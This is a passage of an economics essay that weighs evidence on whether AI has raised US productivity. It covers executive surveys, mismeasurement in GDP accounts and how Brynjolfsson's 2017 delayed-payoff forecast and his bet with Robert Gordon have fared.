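*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, found even smaller effects. Although 69 percent of firms were using AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years. The finance chiefs' expectations implied a larger gain in 2026 alone.

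*Firm Data on AI* (2026) surveyed executives in the same months as Baslandze and colleagues, so timing can't explain the difference. The countries, the types of executive and the wording all differed, and estimates of small effects are evidently sensitive to such differences. Many executives also have little direct experience of AI. Those in the larger survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

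Both surveys are about a year old, and firms were using AI much more within months of them. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured how much text and code ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organizations, produced for its customers. That output grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among firms that had signed up by the start of that period. More text doesn't necessarily mean more useful work, but executives who looked back in late 2025 were mostly judging a period of lighter use.

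### Why so little of the gain reaches the accounts

Bottlenecks are the best-supported explanation, at least in software. GitHub's records show that commits rose much more than releases, and because these are counts, mistaken opinions can't explain the gap. Delay may explain part of it, because the effect on releases built up gradually after developers adopted AI. But the effect of autocomplete also shrinks between commits and releases, and its effect on commits had stopped growing by the end of the 30 weeks. We don't know whether as much of the gain is lost between first draft and finished product in other kinds of work, because nobody has traced it through so many stages.

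The most likely reason people report larger gains than researchers measure is that they misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reports that programmers in the early 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their speed by an average of 40 percentage points. METR knows of no other study that has compared estimates with measurements for the same people. Its report is on a newer survey of 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers, conducted from February to April 2026. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Looking back, respondents also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when programmers in the trial were working more slowly with AI.

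The survey and the trial covered different people, so this doesn't prove that the respondents were wrong. But METR found other reasons for doubt. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier result, reported smaller gains than any other group. It also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. Two had published work it could check, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain.

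Some of the gap between speed and results would exist even if people judged their speedup correctly. The same respondents put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far too long, but that was never very important. The glut of unused apps may have a similar cause, because when programs become easier to make, people make more of the ones that were not worth making before.

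Delayed revenue has the weakest support so far. Baslandze and colleagues favor it because the gain executives reported for 2025 matches the implied gain they expected for 2026, both on average and roughly within each sector. We would see this match if AI improved work in 2025 and customers paid for the improvement a year later. A delay would also fit the early industrial users of AI whose results dipped before they improved. But the 2026 figures are forecasts, and executives who are merely optimistic about AI would also expect next year's revenue to catch up with their impressions.

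The national figures for 2026 give some reason to doubt those forecasts. Weighted to represent the whole economy, the executives' forecasts implied a gain of 1.9 percent from AI. US output per hour grew by 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter. If the forecasts were right, everything other than AI would have contributed only about 0.5 points, a third of the average growth rate before the pandemic. The comparison is rough because the survey measured revenue per worker, which can rise with prices. A better test would compare the executives' forecasts with their firms' actual revenue in 2026.

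## How much AI-related output the statistics could be missing

Much of the gain from AI speeding up tasks never reaches firms' revenue, and official statistics could be missing some of what does. The best precedent for measuring such an omission is *The Productivity J-Curve*, which estimates that counting the intangible capital built around computers would put US total factor productivity 15.9 percent above its official level by the end of 2017.

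Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson could not observe this capital, so they inferred it from how much stock-market value was associated with each dollar of hardware and software. Monopoly profits can also raise that value. They used these ratios to estimate the hidden investment that accompanied each year's recorded spending on hardware and software, then added that investment to output and recalculated TFP.

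A working-paper version put the gap at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004, so official TFP growth was too low by about 0.3 percentage points a year over the next 13 years. It also estimated that the effect of AI-related intangible capital was small but growing.

### The investment needed to hide a point of growth

In an economy that produces roughly $30 trillion a year, hiding one percentage point of growth in output per hour takes a $300 billion rise in uncounted investment, and hiding another point the next year takes a further $300 billion. (The official productivity figures leave out government and some other sectors, so the amounts needed are about a quarter lower.)

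Once earlier hidden capital starts adding to output, hidden investment has to rise by more to keep measured TFP growth a full percentage point too low. If that capital earns 15 percent a year, the first $300 billion adds $45 billion to output in the second year, so firms would have to raise hidden investment by $345 billion that year. The table is based on the assumptions that the economy stays the same size and that hidden capital doesn't wear out.

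| Year | Hidden investment needed to hide a point of growth in output per hour | Hidden investment needed to hide a point of TFP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 billion | $300 billion |
| 2 | $600 billion | $645 billion |
| 3 | $900 billion | $1,040 billion |
| 4 | $1,200 billion | $1,500 billion |
| 5 | $1,500 billion | $2,020 billion |

These sums are easier to judge as working time. If people's time is worth what they would otherwise produce, 1 percent of output corresponds to 1 percent of paid hours, or 24 minutes of a 40-hour week. By the fifth year, the average worker would have to spend at least two hours a week building assets that statisticians don't count.

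### What firms appear to be spending

US statistics do not track what firms spend on retraining staff and redesigning work around AI. In a June blog post, the director of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US GDP, promised experimental statistics on the size of the AI economy by the end of 2026 (Arora, 2026). These are meant to cover the production of AI, such as building data centers and developing algorithms, so they would still leave out this spending.

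Hidden spending can still be estimated roughly from what firms pay for AI itself. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, put US revenue from AI services at $28 billion in 2023, $68 billion in 2024 and $164 billion in 2025. They calculated revenue from the cost of AI computing rather than by adding up companies' sales. They estimated that cost from data centers' electricity use, then assumed that half of the computing served users and that companies charged 1.5 times its cost.

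The next table shows how much growth in output per hour the statistics would miss if each extra dollar spent on AI services came with a given amount of uncounted investment. The last column assumes that AI spending grows as fast in 2026 as it did in 2025.

| Uncounted investment per extra dollar of AI services | Hidden growth, 2024 (points) | Hidden growth, 2025 (points) | Hidden growth, 2026 (points) |
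|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| $1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| $3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The bottom row's ratio of three to one has a precedent in firms' spending around large planning systems, but for AI it is hard to reconcile with how people spend their time. It would mean about $490 billion of hidden investment in 2025, the equivalent of 40 minutes a week for every American worker. If the 41 percent who used generative AI at work had done all of it, each would have spent more than 1.5 hours a week on it. Executives surveyed around the end of that year used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week in total.

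AI companies also charge largely by use, unlike the sellers of planning systems. A firm that gives its agents twice as many assignments pays about twice as much but doesn't have to retrain its staff again. Some of the extra work that AI brings creates no lasting asset. In the Danish survey, more of the new AI-related tasks involved checking output or following rules than involved fitting AI into the workplace.

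The revenue figures are probably too high. In slides for a talk, the economist Avinash Collis put US revenue from generative AI tools at about $7 billion in 2024, a tenth of Korinek and McKelvey's estimate for AI services. Their estimate is higher partly because it starts from all AI computing in US data centers, some of which serves foreign customers or the companies' own needs.

The top two rows are therefore more believable, which suggests that the statistics missed 0.1 to 0.3 points of annual growth through 2025 because of the J-curve, similar to the average for computers after 2004. In 2026 they may have missed half a point or more if AI spending kept growing at the same pace. Growth in output per hour would then be about 3 percent instead of the measured 2.4 percent, provided that most of the redesigns turn out to be useful.

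### What GDP already counts

GDP already includes most of the cost of developing an AI model, so some accounts of the J-curve overstate how much output GDP misses. Sytsma, for example, describes a company that spends $100 million to develop its own AI model, redesign its processes and retrain its workforce, and says that much of this would count as an operating cost. That is right for the redesign and the retraining, but not for most of the cost of developing the model.

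Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, explain the rules with three invented transactions:

- A telephone company pays $100 for a customer-service program that uses AI. BEA counts this as investment in software, and GDP rises by $100.
- The company builds the program itself, with $50 of research and $50 of programming. BEA counts both as investment, so GDP again rises by $100.
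- A software firm pays $25 to use an AI coding tool and sells the resulting program for $100. GDP rises by $100, of which $25 comes from the AI provider and $75 from the software firm.

In the last case the $25 is an intermediate input, meaning the firm uses it up in making something else. Adding it to the $100 program would count the same output twice.

The accounting rules for research matter most for the AI companies. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that computing for research and training cost about $110 billion in 2025, as much as computing for users. National accounts have treated research as investment since an international revision in 2008, so they mostly do count the models, the largest intangible asset of the AI boom, but value them at what they cost to make.

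The statistics are about to start counting data that organizations produce for their own use. BEA's *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset* explains that the 2025 revision of the international standard recommends treating this data as an asset. *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.* (Santiago Calderón, Samuels and Garner, 2026) uses BEA's experimental estimates for the United States to recalculate the sources of growth from 2002 to 2024. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal rules for AI, counting data as an asset raises the contribution of information technology capital to GDP growth by about a third.

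The increase of a third applies to only one part of growth. If this capital had contributed 0.6 percentage points a year, for example, it would now contribute 0.8. Some of the extra 0.2 points would come out of TFP, because economists would attribute to data some growth they previously couldn't explain.

Statisticians could also miss some output by misapplying the rules. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), an accounting study of the AI boom, warns that official statistics may misclassify some AI servers as intermediate inputs. If statisticians misclassify an imported server this way, they subtract it as an import without counting it as investment, so measured GDP is too low by the server's full price.

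### In-house software

GDP includes software that firms write for themselves, but it may not reflect that AI has made this software cheaper to produce. Nobody sells the software, so statisticians have no market price for it and value it at what it cost to make, which is mostly programmers' pay.

Suppose a bank pays its programmers $20 million a year, and AI lets them finish 30 percent more software. At the old cost per program, their work is now worth $26 million, but the national accounts still show $20 million plus whatever the bank spent on AI. If the bank instead cuts its programming staff and makes the same software for $15.4 million, recorded investment falls by 23 percent even though the bank is no worse off. Adjusting for inflation would correct the error if the price index showed that in-house software had become cheaper, but an index that follows programmers' pay would not.

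The possible effect on national output is small because software is only about 2 percent of US GDP. If half of that software were produced in-house and AI had raised the true volume of that half by 30 percent, the accounts would be missing 0.3 percent of GDP, or about $90 billion. Over two years, this would lower measured growth by 0.15 percentage points a year.

Even that estimate is probably too high. The 30 percent is the rise in software releases among GitHub developers who had adopted every kind of AI tool, and many programmers use AI less. The additional software may also be worth less than the old, since many new apps have hardly any users. If in-house programs do turn out to be valuable, they will help the bank serve its customers with less labor, which will raise measured productivity.

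### Free chatbots

Consumers get much of their AI for free, and GDP records what people pay. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a working paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, estimated the benefit to consumers by asking Americans in surveys whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a certain sum. The lab's online guide to this research, also titled *What is generative AI worth?*, explains that people who give up a product also save its price, so their answers measure the benefit beyond anything they pay.

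| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult users | 98 million | 115 million |
| Average sum needed to give up AI for a month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median sum | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Total benefit per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The total comes from multiplying the average by the number of users and by 12 months. The average is much higher than the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. Collis's slides, which also use the $98 average, show that 56 percent of users would rather keep AI than receive $1. The share falls to 42 percent at $20, 28 percent at $150 and 12 percent at $400. Joining the points on this curve with straight lines also gives an average of $98, and about half of that comes from the part of the curve between $150 and $400. The total therefore depends heavily on a few people's answers to questions about large sums.

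The benefit rose by $56 billion in eight months, equivalent to almost 0.3 percent of GDP a year. But GDP doesn't include this kind of benefit for any product. A household that would pay $1,000 a year for tap water but is charged $300 adds only $300 to GDP. Including the extra value of chatbots but not of water would make AI look more important than it is. The survey question also covered all uses of AI, so the answers may include help at work that already appears in an employer's output.

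A narrower correction would value free chatbots at what they cost to provide. When a company answers a free user's question, it pays for computing and electricity but records no sale. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate includes this free use because it is based on computing instead of revenue. By their figures, computing for users cost about $65 billion more in 2025 than in 2024. Even if the whole increase had gone to free users, counting it would have added only about 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth, and the true figure must be well below that because many users pay.

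### Better AI and better services

The largest numbers in this debate come from adjusting for quality. If a computer costs the same as last year's but is twice as fast, statisticians may treat its price as halved and its real output as doubled. BEA already adjusts for quality in packaged software and cloud computing.

Korinek and McKelvey make a much larger adjustment for AI. They find that the price per word fragment of output from a model of fixed ability falls by 97 percent a year. Because models' answers also become about 2.2 times as long each year, they calculate that the effective price falls by 94 percent. A dollar therefore buys about 16 times as much AI as it did a year earlier. Combining this with growth in spending and a smaller adjustment for training, they estimate that real AI production grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025.

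Korinek and McKelvey's "AI GDP" for 2025 is $31 trillion at 2023 prices, about as large as the whole US economy, but $250 billion at 2025 prices. The larger figure measures capability and is a poor guide to economic value. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) points out that extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users once the tools are good enough for what they need.

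Most AI services are also intermediate inputs, so adjusting for their quality leaves total GDP unchanged. Suppose the $25 coding tool becomes twice as good at the same price. Statisticians who adjust for this would double both the AI provider's real output and the software firm's real input. If the finished program is still worth $100, the adjustment only moves credit for it from the software firm to the AI provider.

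Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality gains had passed directly into final products, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They present these as upper limits and do not claim that measurement errors from AI are yet large enough to change the headline figures much.

The statistics could still miss some of the output of services that firms produce with AI. Sytsma explains that the output of a hospital or a law firm is much harder to define than that of a car factory. If AI helps a doctor make a more accurate diagnosis for the same fee, the statistics will probably count it as an ordinary visit. Software is a related problem, because Carollo and colleagues note that its price has risen, which may partly reflect new AI features. When a firm pays $110 for a program that used to cost $100, statisticians have to decide how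 much of the extra $10 is inflation and how much is a better product.

The survey of finance chiefs gives a rough ceiling for this omission. They reported a gain in output per worker for 2025 that was 1.2 percentage points higher than their answers about revenue and staff implied. If the whole difference came from better service at no extra charge to customers, official statistics could have missed up to 1.2 percent of output that year. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so most of the extra gain they reported probably did not happen.

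### What earlier statistics missed

Together, these omissions might have lowered measured growth by about half a percentage point a year through 2025, and perhaps by a full point in 2026. This estimate treats the weaker evidence on services cautiously. A correction of that size would be similar to the boost from a past general-purpose technology, and far smaller than the 5 to 10 points that would put growth outside modern experience.

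Even this makes AI look too good compared with earlier technologies, because the statistics also missed some of their benefits. Korinek and McKelvey cite a finding that the official price index for telephone service overstated inflation by about 2.3 points a year because it left out mobile phones. Official figures also understated how fast computer chip prices were falling. Most of the 15.9 percent gap in *The Productivity J-Curve* had opened by 2004, so measured growth during the computer boom was also too low.

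Missed output can explain why growth looks weaker now than during the computer boom only if statisticians are missing more growth now than they did then. Output per hour grew by 3.3 percent a year during the boom and by 2.4 percent over the latest year, a difference of 0.9 percentage points. If statisticians missed 0.5 points a year during the boom, they would have to be missing 1.4 points now for actual growth to be the same in both periods.

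When productivity growth slowed after the mid-2000s, some people blamed uncounted digital services, and economists tested that explanation. Korinek and McKelvey report that two studies, one of them by Syverson, found that the measurement errors were real but too small to explain the slowdown. The slowdown also did not follow the pattern across countries that such errors would have produced. There is some reason to think the omission has grown, because AI spending has more than doubled each year. But uncounted investment usually accompanies counted investment, and CSIS found that the total capital stock has grown more slowly than before the pandemic.

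Korinek and McKelvey accept the lesson from earlier eras but think AI may eventually break the pattern. Better chips and free websites helped people do things, so human time and attention limited their benefits. If AI replaces human labor instead, that limit weakens, and the errors in the statistics could become much larger.

But AI's effect should also become easier to see as it replaces labor. If an insurer handles the same number of claims with half the staff, its output per hour doubles in the official figures, even if statisticians measure the quality of its service badly. Korinek and McKelvey themselves expect that once AI competes directly with human workers, the price of AI will stop falling so fast and its growth may appear in headline statistics, perhaps abruptly. Measurement errors could therefore hide the early part of a very large change, but probably not one that has already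 replaced much of the workforce.

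## How the 2017 forecast of a delayed payoff has fared

Some of AI's payoff may be missing from the figures because it has not happened yet. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson made the best-known case for such a delay in September 2017, five years before ChatGPT, in the chapter that also described the J-curve. They wanted to explain how productivity growth could be so slow while AI was improving fast. US output per hour had grown by only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, less than half the 2.8 percent of 1995 to 2004. Growth had also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries for which the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, had data. Yet between 2010 and 2016, the best programs' error rate at labeling photos in ImageNet, a standard test, fell from over 30 percent to less than 5 percent, about the same as people's.

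### Four explanations for slow growth

The simplest explanation was that the optimists' hopes for AI were false. Similar hopes had failed before. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky was wrong when he predicted in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took these failures seriously but thought it was too early to dismiss the optimists, because even a few existing uses of AI could add noticeably to growth.

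Four studies using different methods and data had found that mismeasurement, the next possible explanation, was not the main cause of the slowdown.

A third possibility was that a few firms were capturing the gains while others wasted resources fighting over them. Two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time were online ad targeting and automated trading, where one company's gain is often another's loss. The productivity gap between leading firms and average ones had also widened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that gains can be very unequal without firms wasting enough to cancel them out.

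"Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox" favored implementation lags as the explanation because they allow both the optimists and the statistics to be right. Investors' expectations should differ most from statistics about past output when a new technology is about to change the economy. Earlier technologies had also been slow to take hold. At least half of US factories still had no electric power in 1919, about thirty years after the switch to modern alternating current began. In the two decades after the dot-com boom, the biggest change in retail was the spread of warehouse stores and supercenters, even though online shopping had been widely discussed. Established firms can be especially slow to change because they are organized around the old way of working and are good at it.

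Brynjolfsson and colleagues added that the more a technology requires firms to reorganize, the longer its payoff takes. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because supporters can take another disappointing decade as a sign that the technology is even more important than it seemed.

### The comparison with 1890–1940

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared US labor productivity since 1970 with its path from 1890 to 1940, when electric motors and internal combustion engines were spreading. They lined up 1915 with 1995 and found a similar pattern.

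| | Electricity and engines | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 years of slow growth | 1890–1915 | 1970–1995 |
| A decade of fast growth | 1915–1924 | 1995–2004 |
| Another slowdown | 1924–1932 | From 2004 |
| Another acceleration | 1933–1940 (2.7% a year) | Not yet visible in 2017 |

The two eras are 80 years apart on this chart, so an exact repeat would have brought the second acceleration between 2013 and 2020. Instead, productivity grew about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019, according to CSIS. The acceleration was already four years late when Brynjolfsson and colleagues presented the comparison.

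They did not offer it as a timetable, though, and said the earlier breakout did not guarantee another. They concluded from it only that slow growth can come before fast growth and that a general-purpose technology can raise growth in more than one wave. The second conclusion rests on a doubtful example, because 1933 was the low point of the Great Depression and some of the growth that followed was probably recovery.

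### No date and no size

Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not say when growth would rise or by how much. They described themselves as "humble about our ability to foretell the future" and found "some cause for optimism" in the evidence. They said that if AI was a false hope, growth would never recover and the optimists would have to lower their expectations. But because they set no deadline, optimists could respond to continued weak growth by waiting longer.

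Brynjolfsson was more specific in a later interview with Fortune (2023), predicting "about a doubling of productivity growth in the coming decade." The interviewer had put growth since 2005 at about 1.5 percent a year, so a doubling would mean 3 percent. Growth has been about 2.5 percent a year since the interview. To average 3 percent over the decade, growth would have to be about 3.2 percent a year for the remaining seven years.

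Inside View (2025) quotes a passage from The Atlantic in which he said AI was in "the early, negative part of the J-curve" and expected productivity to take off by the second half of the 2020s.

### Drivers and call centers

The 2017 chapter contains two numerical examples. In one, the number of drivers falls from 3.5 million to 1.5 million, which would add 0.17 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. The other concerns call centers, which employed about 2.2 million Americans in 2015. Most callers ask versions of a few basic questions, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought voice recognition and question-answering software could plausibly handle 60 to 70 percent of calls. If call centers needed 60 percent fewer workers, output per worker across the economy would rise by about 1 percent, or 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade.

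These were illustrations, and the ten-year timeline was only an assumption. But about ten years have now passed, and neither change has come close to happening.

Heavy-truck drivers alone held more than 2 million US jobs in 2024, so the total number of drivers was well above 1.5 million. Driverless cars are on the road, but Waymo, Google's sister company and the largest US operator, had only a few thousand at the end of 2025. If 3,000 cars each replaced three full-time drivers, they would do the work of 9,000 people, less than half a percent of the 2 million in the example.

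Customer service representatives, a broader group than call-center workers, held about 2.8 million US jobs in both 2016 and 2024. That is much closer to Frank Levy's forecast of no growth in these jobs between 2014 and 2024, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cited as a more pessimistic view of the technology. Levy also expected the number of long-distance truck drivers to grow by about 2 percent, with automation eliminating only 55,000 jobs.

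AI reached call centers, but at first it mostly helped the people who worked there. Brynjolfsson's later study found a 14 percent gain in output per worker, and he told Fortune that the tool augmented workers and did not replace them. If all 2.2 million call-center workers had become 14 percent more productive, call centers could have handled the same calls with about 270,000 fewer people. That would have raised national output per worker by about 0.2 percent, a fifth of the gain in the illustration.

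These job counts end in 2024, before AI agents that can deal with a customer from start to finish had spread widely. There are some signs of change since then. In the McKinsey podcast *Is the AI productivity story at a turning point?*, Brynjolfsson said employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 or 17 percent, compared with 13 percent when he first studied it. Some of the decline may be employers correcting earlier overhiring.

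The two changes that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used to illustrate their optimism would have added only about 0.27 percentage points to annual productivity growth, even if both had happened on schedule. Growth actually rose by almost four times as much without either of them, from 1.3 percent in 2005–2016 to 2.3 percent since late 2019.

### The bet with Robert Gordon

Brynjolfsson's clearest forecast is a bet with Robert Gordon, a Northwestern University economist who had argued that the computer boom was a one-time event. Andrew McAfee, a longtime co-author of Brynjolfsson's, gives the terms in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026). Brynjolfsson wins if US productivity growth in the private nonfarm business sector averages more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The stakes are $400, though Brynjolfsson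 told Marketplace that it was "more of a reputational bet" (*Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*, 2025).

Gordon doubted that AI could automate a large enough share of tasks to change the wider economy much. He also told Marketplace that smartphones and apps were minor compared with replacing horses with trucks and trains with airplanes.

So far, Brynjolfsson is well ahead. A rough calculation, ignoring compounding, shows what Gordon would need:

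- growth needed for an average of 1.8 percent over ten years: 10 × 1.8 = 18 percent
- growth from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026: 6.75 × 2.3 = about 15.5 percent
- growth left for the remaining 3.25 years: 2.5 percent, or about 0.8 percent a year

Gordon therefore wins only if growth averages about 0.8 percent a year or less until the end of 2029, roughly half its rate in the 2010s. If revisions to past data lowered average growth so far to 2.1 percent, he would win with growth of up to about 1.2 percent a year.

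According to Kelly Education's *Technology & innovation*, a briefing that summarizes a Bloomberg article, Gordon said in 2026 that he was "clearly going to lose" his bet with Brynjolfsson. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were more cautious, giving Brynjolfsson a 66 percent chance of winning in its *Long Bets series*, though only 14 people had taken part. A one-in-three chance of growth as low as Gordon needs seems too high, unless a severe recession or a large data revision is more likely than it looks.

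The bet was also easier for Brynjolfsson to win than it first seemed. He needed productivity growth to average more than 1.8 percent. McAfee reports Gordon's figure of 1.1 percent for average growth in the 2010s, which would mean growth had to accelerate by more than 60 percent. By more recent estimates, growth in the 2010s was about 1.5 percent, so it had to accelerate by about 20 percent. Growth has averaged 2.2 percent since 1947, so Brynjolfsson could win even if growth was slightly below that average.

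The terms of the bet also don't mention AI, so Brynjolfsson would win even if new businesses and the end of labor hoarding had caused the whole pickup. The result is strong evidence against Gordon's expectation of slow growth in the 2020s, but we can learn little from it about whether he was right about AI.

Gordon seems to have changed his mind about AI. In March 2025 he told Marketplace, "It's not going to be a revolution." About a year later, according to Kelly Education, he estimated that AI would transform or eliminate about a third of US white-collar jobs within five years. Although "transform" can mean almost anything, the estimate is striking coming from the best-known skeptic.

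### The Congressional Budget Office and Goldman Sachs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the Congressional Budget Office also became more pessimistic in 2017, cutting its forecast of annual labor productivity growth over the next ten years to 1.5 percent, from 1.8 percent a year earlier. That reduction would leave the economy about 3 percent smaller after ten years, a loss of almost $600 billion based on the size of the economy in 2017.

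The cut was in the wrong direction. If productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 2017 to 2019, its growth has averaged about 2 percent a year since the start of 2017. The budget office may have used a somewhat different measure of productivity, but the half-point gap is probably large enough for the conclusion to hold anyway.

| Forecast | Predicted annual growth | Actual growth so far |
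|---|---|---|
| Budget office, 2016 | 1.8% over ten years | About 2% since the start of 2017 |
| Budget office, 2017 | 1.5% over ten years | About 2% since the start of 2017 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2017 | Faster than 1.3%, at no stated date | 2.3% since late 2019 |
| Gordon's side of the bet | 1.8% or less, 2020–2029 | 2.3% since late 2019 |
| Brynjolfsson's side of the bet | More than 1.8%, 2020–2029 | 2.3% since late 2019 |
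| Brynjolfsson, 2023 | About 3% over ten years | About 2.5% since 2023 |

The budget office lowered its productivity forecast after a slow decade. In February 2026, after several years of faster growth, it included a gain from AI for the first time. CSIS warns that the government is now counting on such gains to offset the costs of trade barriers and immigration restrictions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had warned against assuming that a slow decade would continue, and the same caution applies to a few fast years.

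It is too early to judge the investment bank Goldman Sachs's forecast that generative AI could raise US productivity by 15 percent over ten years once firms have widely adopted it. That is about 1.4 percentage points a year, near the top of the range for past general-purpose technologies. Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank, told Marketplace in March 2025 that the economy-wide effects still looked "quite negligible" and that AI would need a couple of years to show up in the federal data. If he is right, the effect should appear in about 2027.

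### The claim that a harvest has begun

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that the AI productivity take-off was finally visible. He said the US economy was "transitioning out of this investment phase into a harvest phase" in which earlier efforts turn into measurable output. Ma (2026) describes the evidence in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters expected strong fourth-quarter GDP growth of 3.7 percent. Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade.

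The jobs revision accounts for little of this. The 403,000 jobs it removed are about a quarter of 1 percent of US employment, so removing them would raise productivity growth during the year by at most about a quarter of a percentage point.

A more serious problem is that productivity also rose by 2.7 percent in 2024, as Marketplace reported in early 2025. Yet in September 2025 Brynjolfsson still placed AI in the negative part of the J-curve. If 2.7 percent growth was compatible with the investment phase in 2024, the same rate in 2025 can't by itself show that the payoff had begun.

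Brynjolfsson said that confirming the trend would take several more periods of strong productivity growth, and that political or monetary shocks could interrupt it. Growth was then weak in the first half of 2026 and very strong in the third quarter. Over the latest full year it was 2.4 percent, slightly below the rate he had described as a take-off.

Others questioned whether the use of AI was the cause. The Decoder, in *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, suggested that his biggest mistake might be overlooking that spending on AI infrastructure was driving the growth. It added that many companies can't tell how much their office workers' output has improved because they have no reliable measure of it from before AI. Slok was also unconvinced that month, and found no sign of AI in profit margins or earnings forecasts at large companies outside the seven biggest technology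 stocks.

Luck of CSIS rejects a more favorable comparison, between the present and the years just before the computer boom. From 1987 to 1995, output grew by about 3 percent a year and productivity by about 1.5 percent, and working hours also increased. During the recent pickup in productivity, hours have grown little or not at all, although slow growth in the supply of workers may explain much of that.

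Brynjolfsson was more cautious on the McKinsey podcast, where he spoke of "early signs" in the national statistics and said that the gains were clear in some companies but not yet widespread. He added that most companies were struggling to reorganize their work around AI. That fits poorly with an economy leaving its investment phase, because reorganizing is the investment that the J-curve describes. A few companies may be seeing returns while most have barely begun this investment.

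Brynjolfsson and Rock, two of the three economists who made the 2017 forecast, founded Workhelix with McAfee and James Milin. The company helps businesses adopt AI, so its founders stand to gain financially if executives believe the payoff has arrived. McAfee mentions the company in a note to his essay and invites readers to get in touch.

This is a reason to pay attention to the third co-author, Syverson, whom McAfee does not list as a founder, though it doesn't make Brynjolfsson wrong, since anyone can check the official data he relied on. In an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson wrote that it was too early to know with much precision where the economy is on AI's J-curve.

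### Which AI, and when the clock started

Rock agrees with Brynjolfsson that AI has probably already raised measured productivity. According to McAfee's essay, Rock attributes the gains to the machine learning of the 2010s, which companies use for tasks such as predicting demand or recommending products, and thinks generative AI is still too new to affect national figures. Brynjolfsson's article in the Financial Times, by contrast, highlighted a small group of users who were automating whole workflows with AI agents.

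Rock's version fits the dates better. Productivity growth sped up in about mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed but roughly ten years after machine learning began improving rapidly at recognizing images. Rock's version also fits the finding that the benefits of firms' spending on information technology peak after about seven years. And the 2017 forecast was about machine learning.

Some of the evidence against AI as the cause also doesn't apply to it. Researchers who compare industries by their use of Claude are measuring generative AI. The lack of a relationship between that use and productivity growth is little evidence about the effect of software that predicts when a machine will need repair.

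AI investment in the mid-2010s was probably too small to have raised national productivity growth by most of a percentage point a few years later. Worldwide investment in private AI companies rose from $589 million in 2012 to just over $5 billion in 2016. The 2016 figure was less than 0.03 percent of US output, although it excludes what large technology companies spent on their own AI. Much of the money spent on self-driving cars had produced almost nothing that customers could use. *The Productivity J-Curve*, which Rock co-wrote, used data through 2017, and its working-paper version found that the effect of AI-related intangible capital was still small.

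The choice of starting date also affects what the data can prove. Brynjolfsson told Marketplace that electricity took about 30 years to pay off fully, and that he expected AI to be much faster because it needs no special hardware or skills. Counting from 2012, a lag of up to 30 years would allow a payoff any time before 2042. Counting from ChatGPT's release, a payoff by 2025 would mean that AI took only about a tenth as long as electricity. Anyone who can choose both the starting date and the lag can fit the theory to almost any acceleration.

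If Rock is right, the current pickup is the delayed effect of an earlier technology, and generative AI's own effect is still to come. Today's growth would then be a poor measure of what generative AI can do, whether it seems impressive or disappointing.

### Direction, timing, cause and mechanism

Brynjolfsson and colleagues correctly predicted that productivity growth would rise, while Gordon and the Congressional Budget Office expected it to stay low. Even by Syverson's more modest estimate, growth rose from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year, which he calculates would make GDP per person 7 percent higher after a decade than it would otherwise have been. But predicting a rise from 1.3 percent was not very risky, because that rate was far below the average since 1947. Someone who knew nothing about AI and expected growth to return to its average would have predicted the rise just as well.

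The 2017 forecast gave no date, so we can't score its timing. Brynjolfsson will probably win the bet, which did have a date. His 2023 prediction of a doubling is a harder test, and growth is currently below the rate it requires.

The claim about cause remains unproven. Carollo and colleagues attribute the pickup mainly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI, which is consistent with Rock's explanation but also with explanations that don't involve AI. The failure of the two illustrations also matters here, because they were the only specific ways AI could raise productivity for which Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated a gain in national growth.

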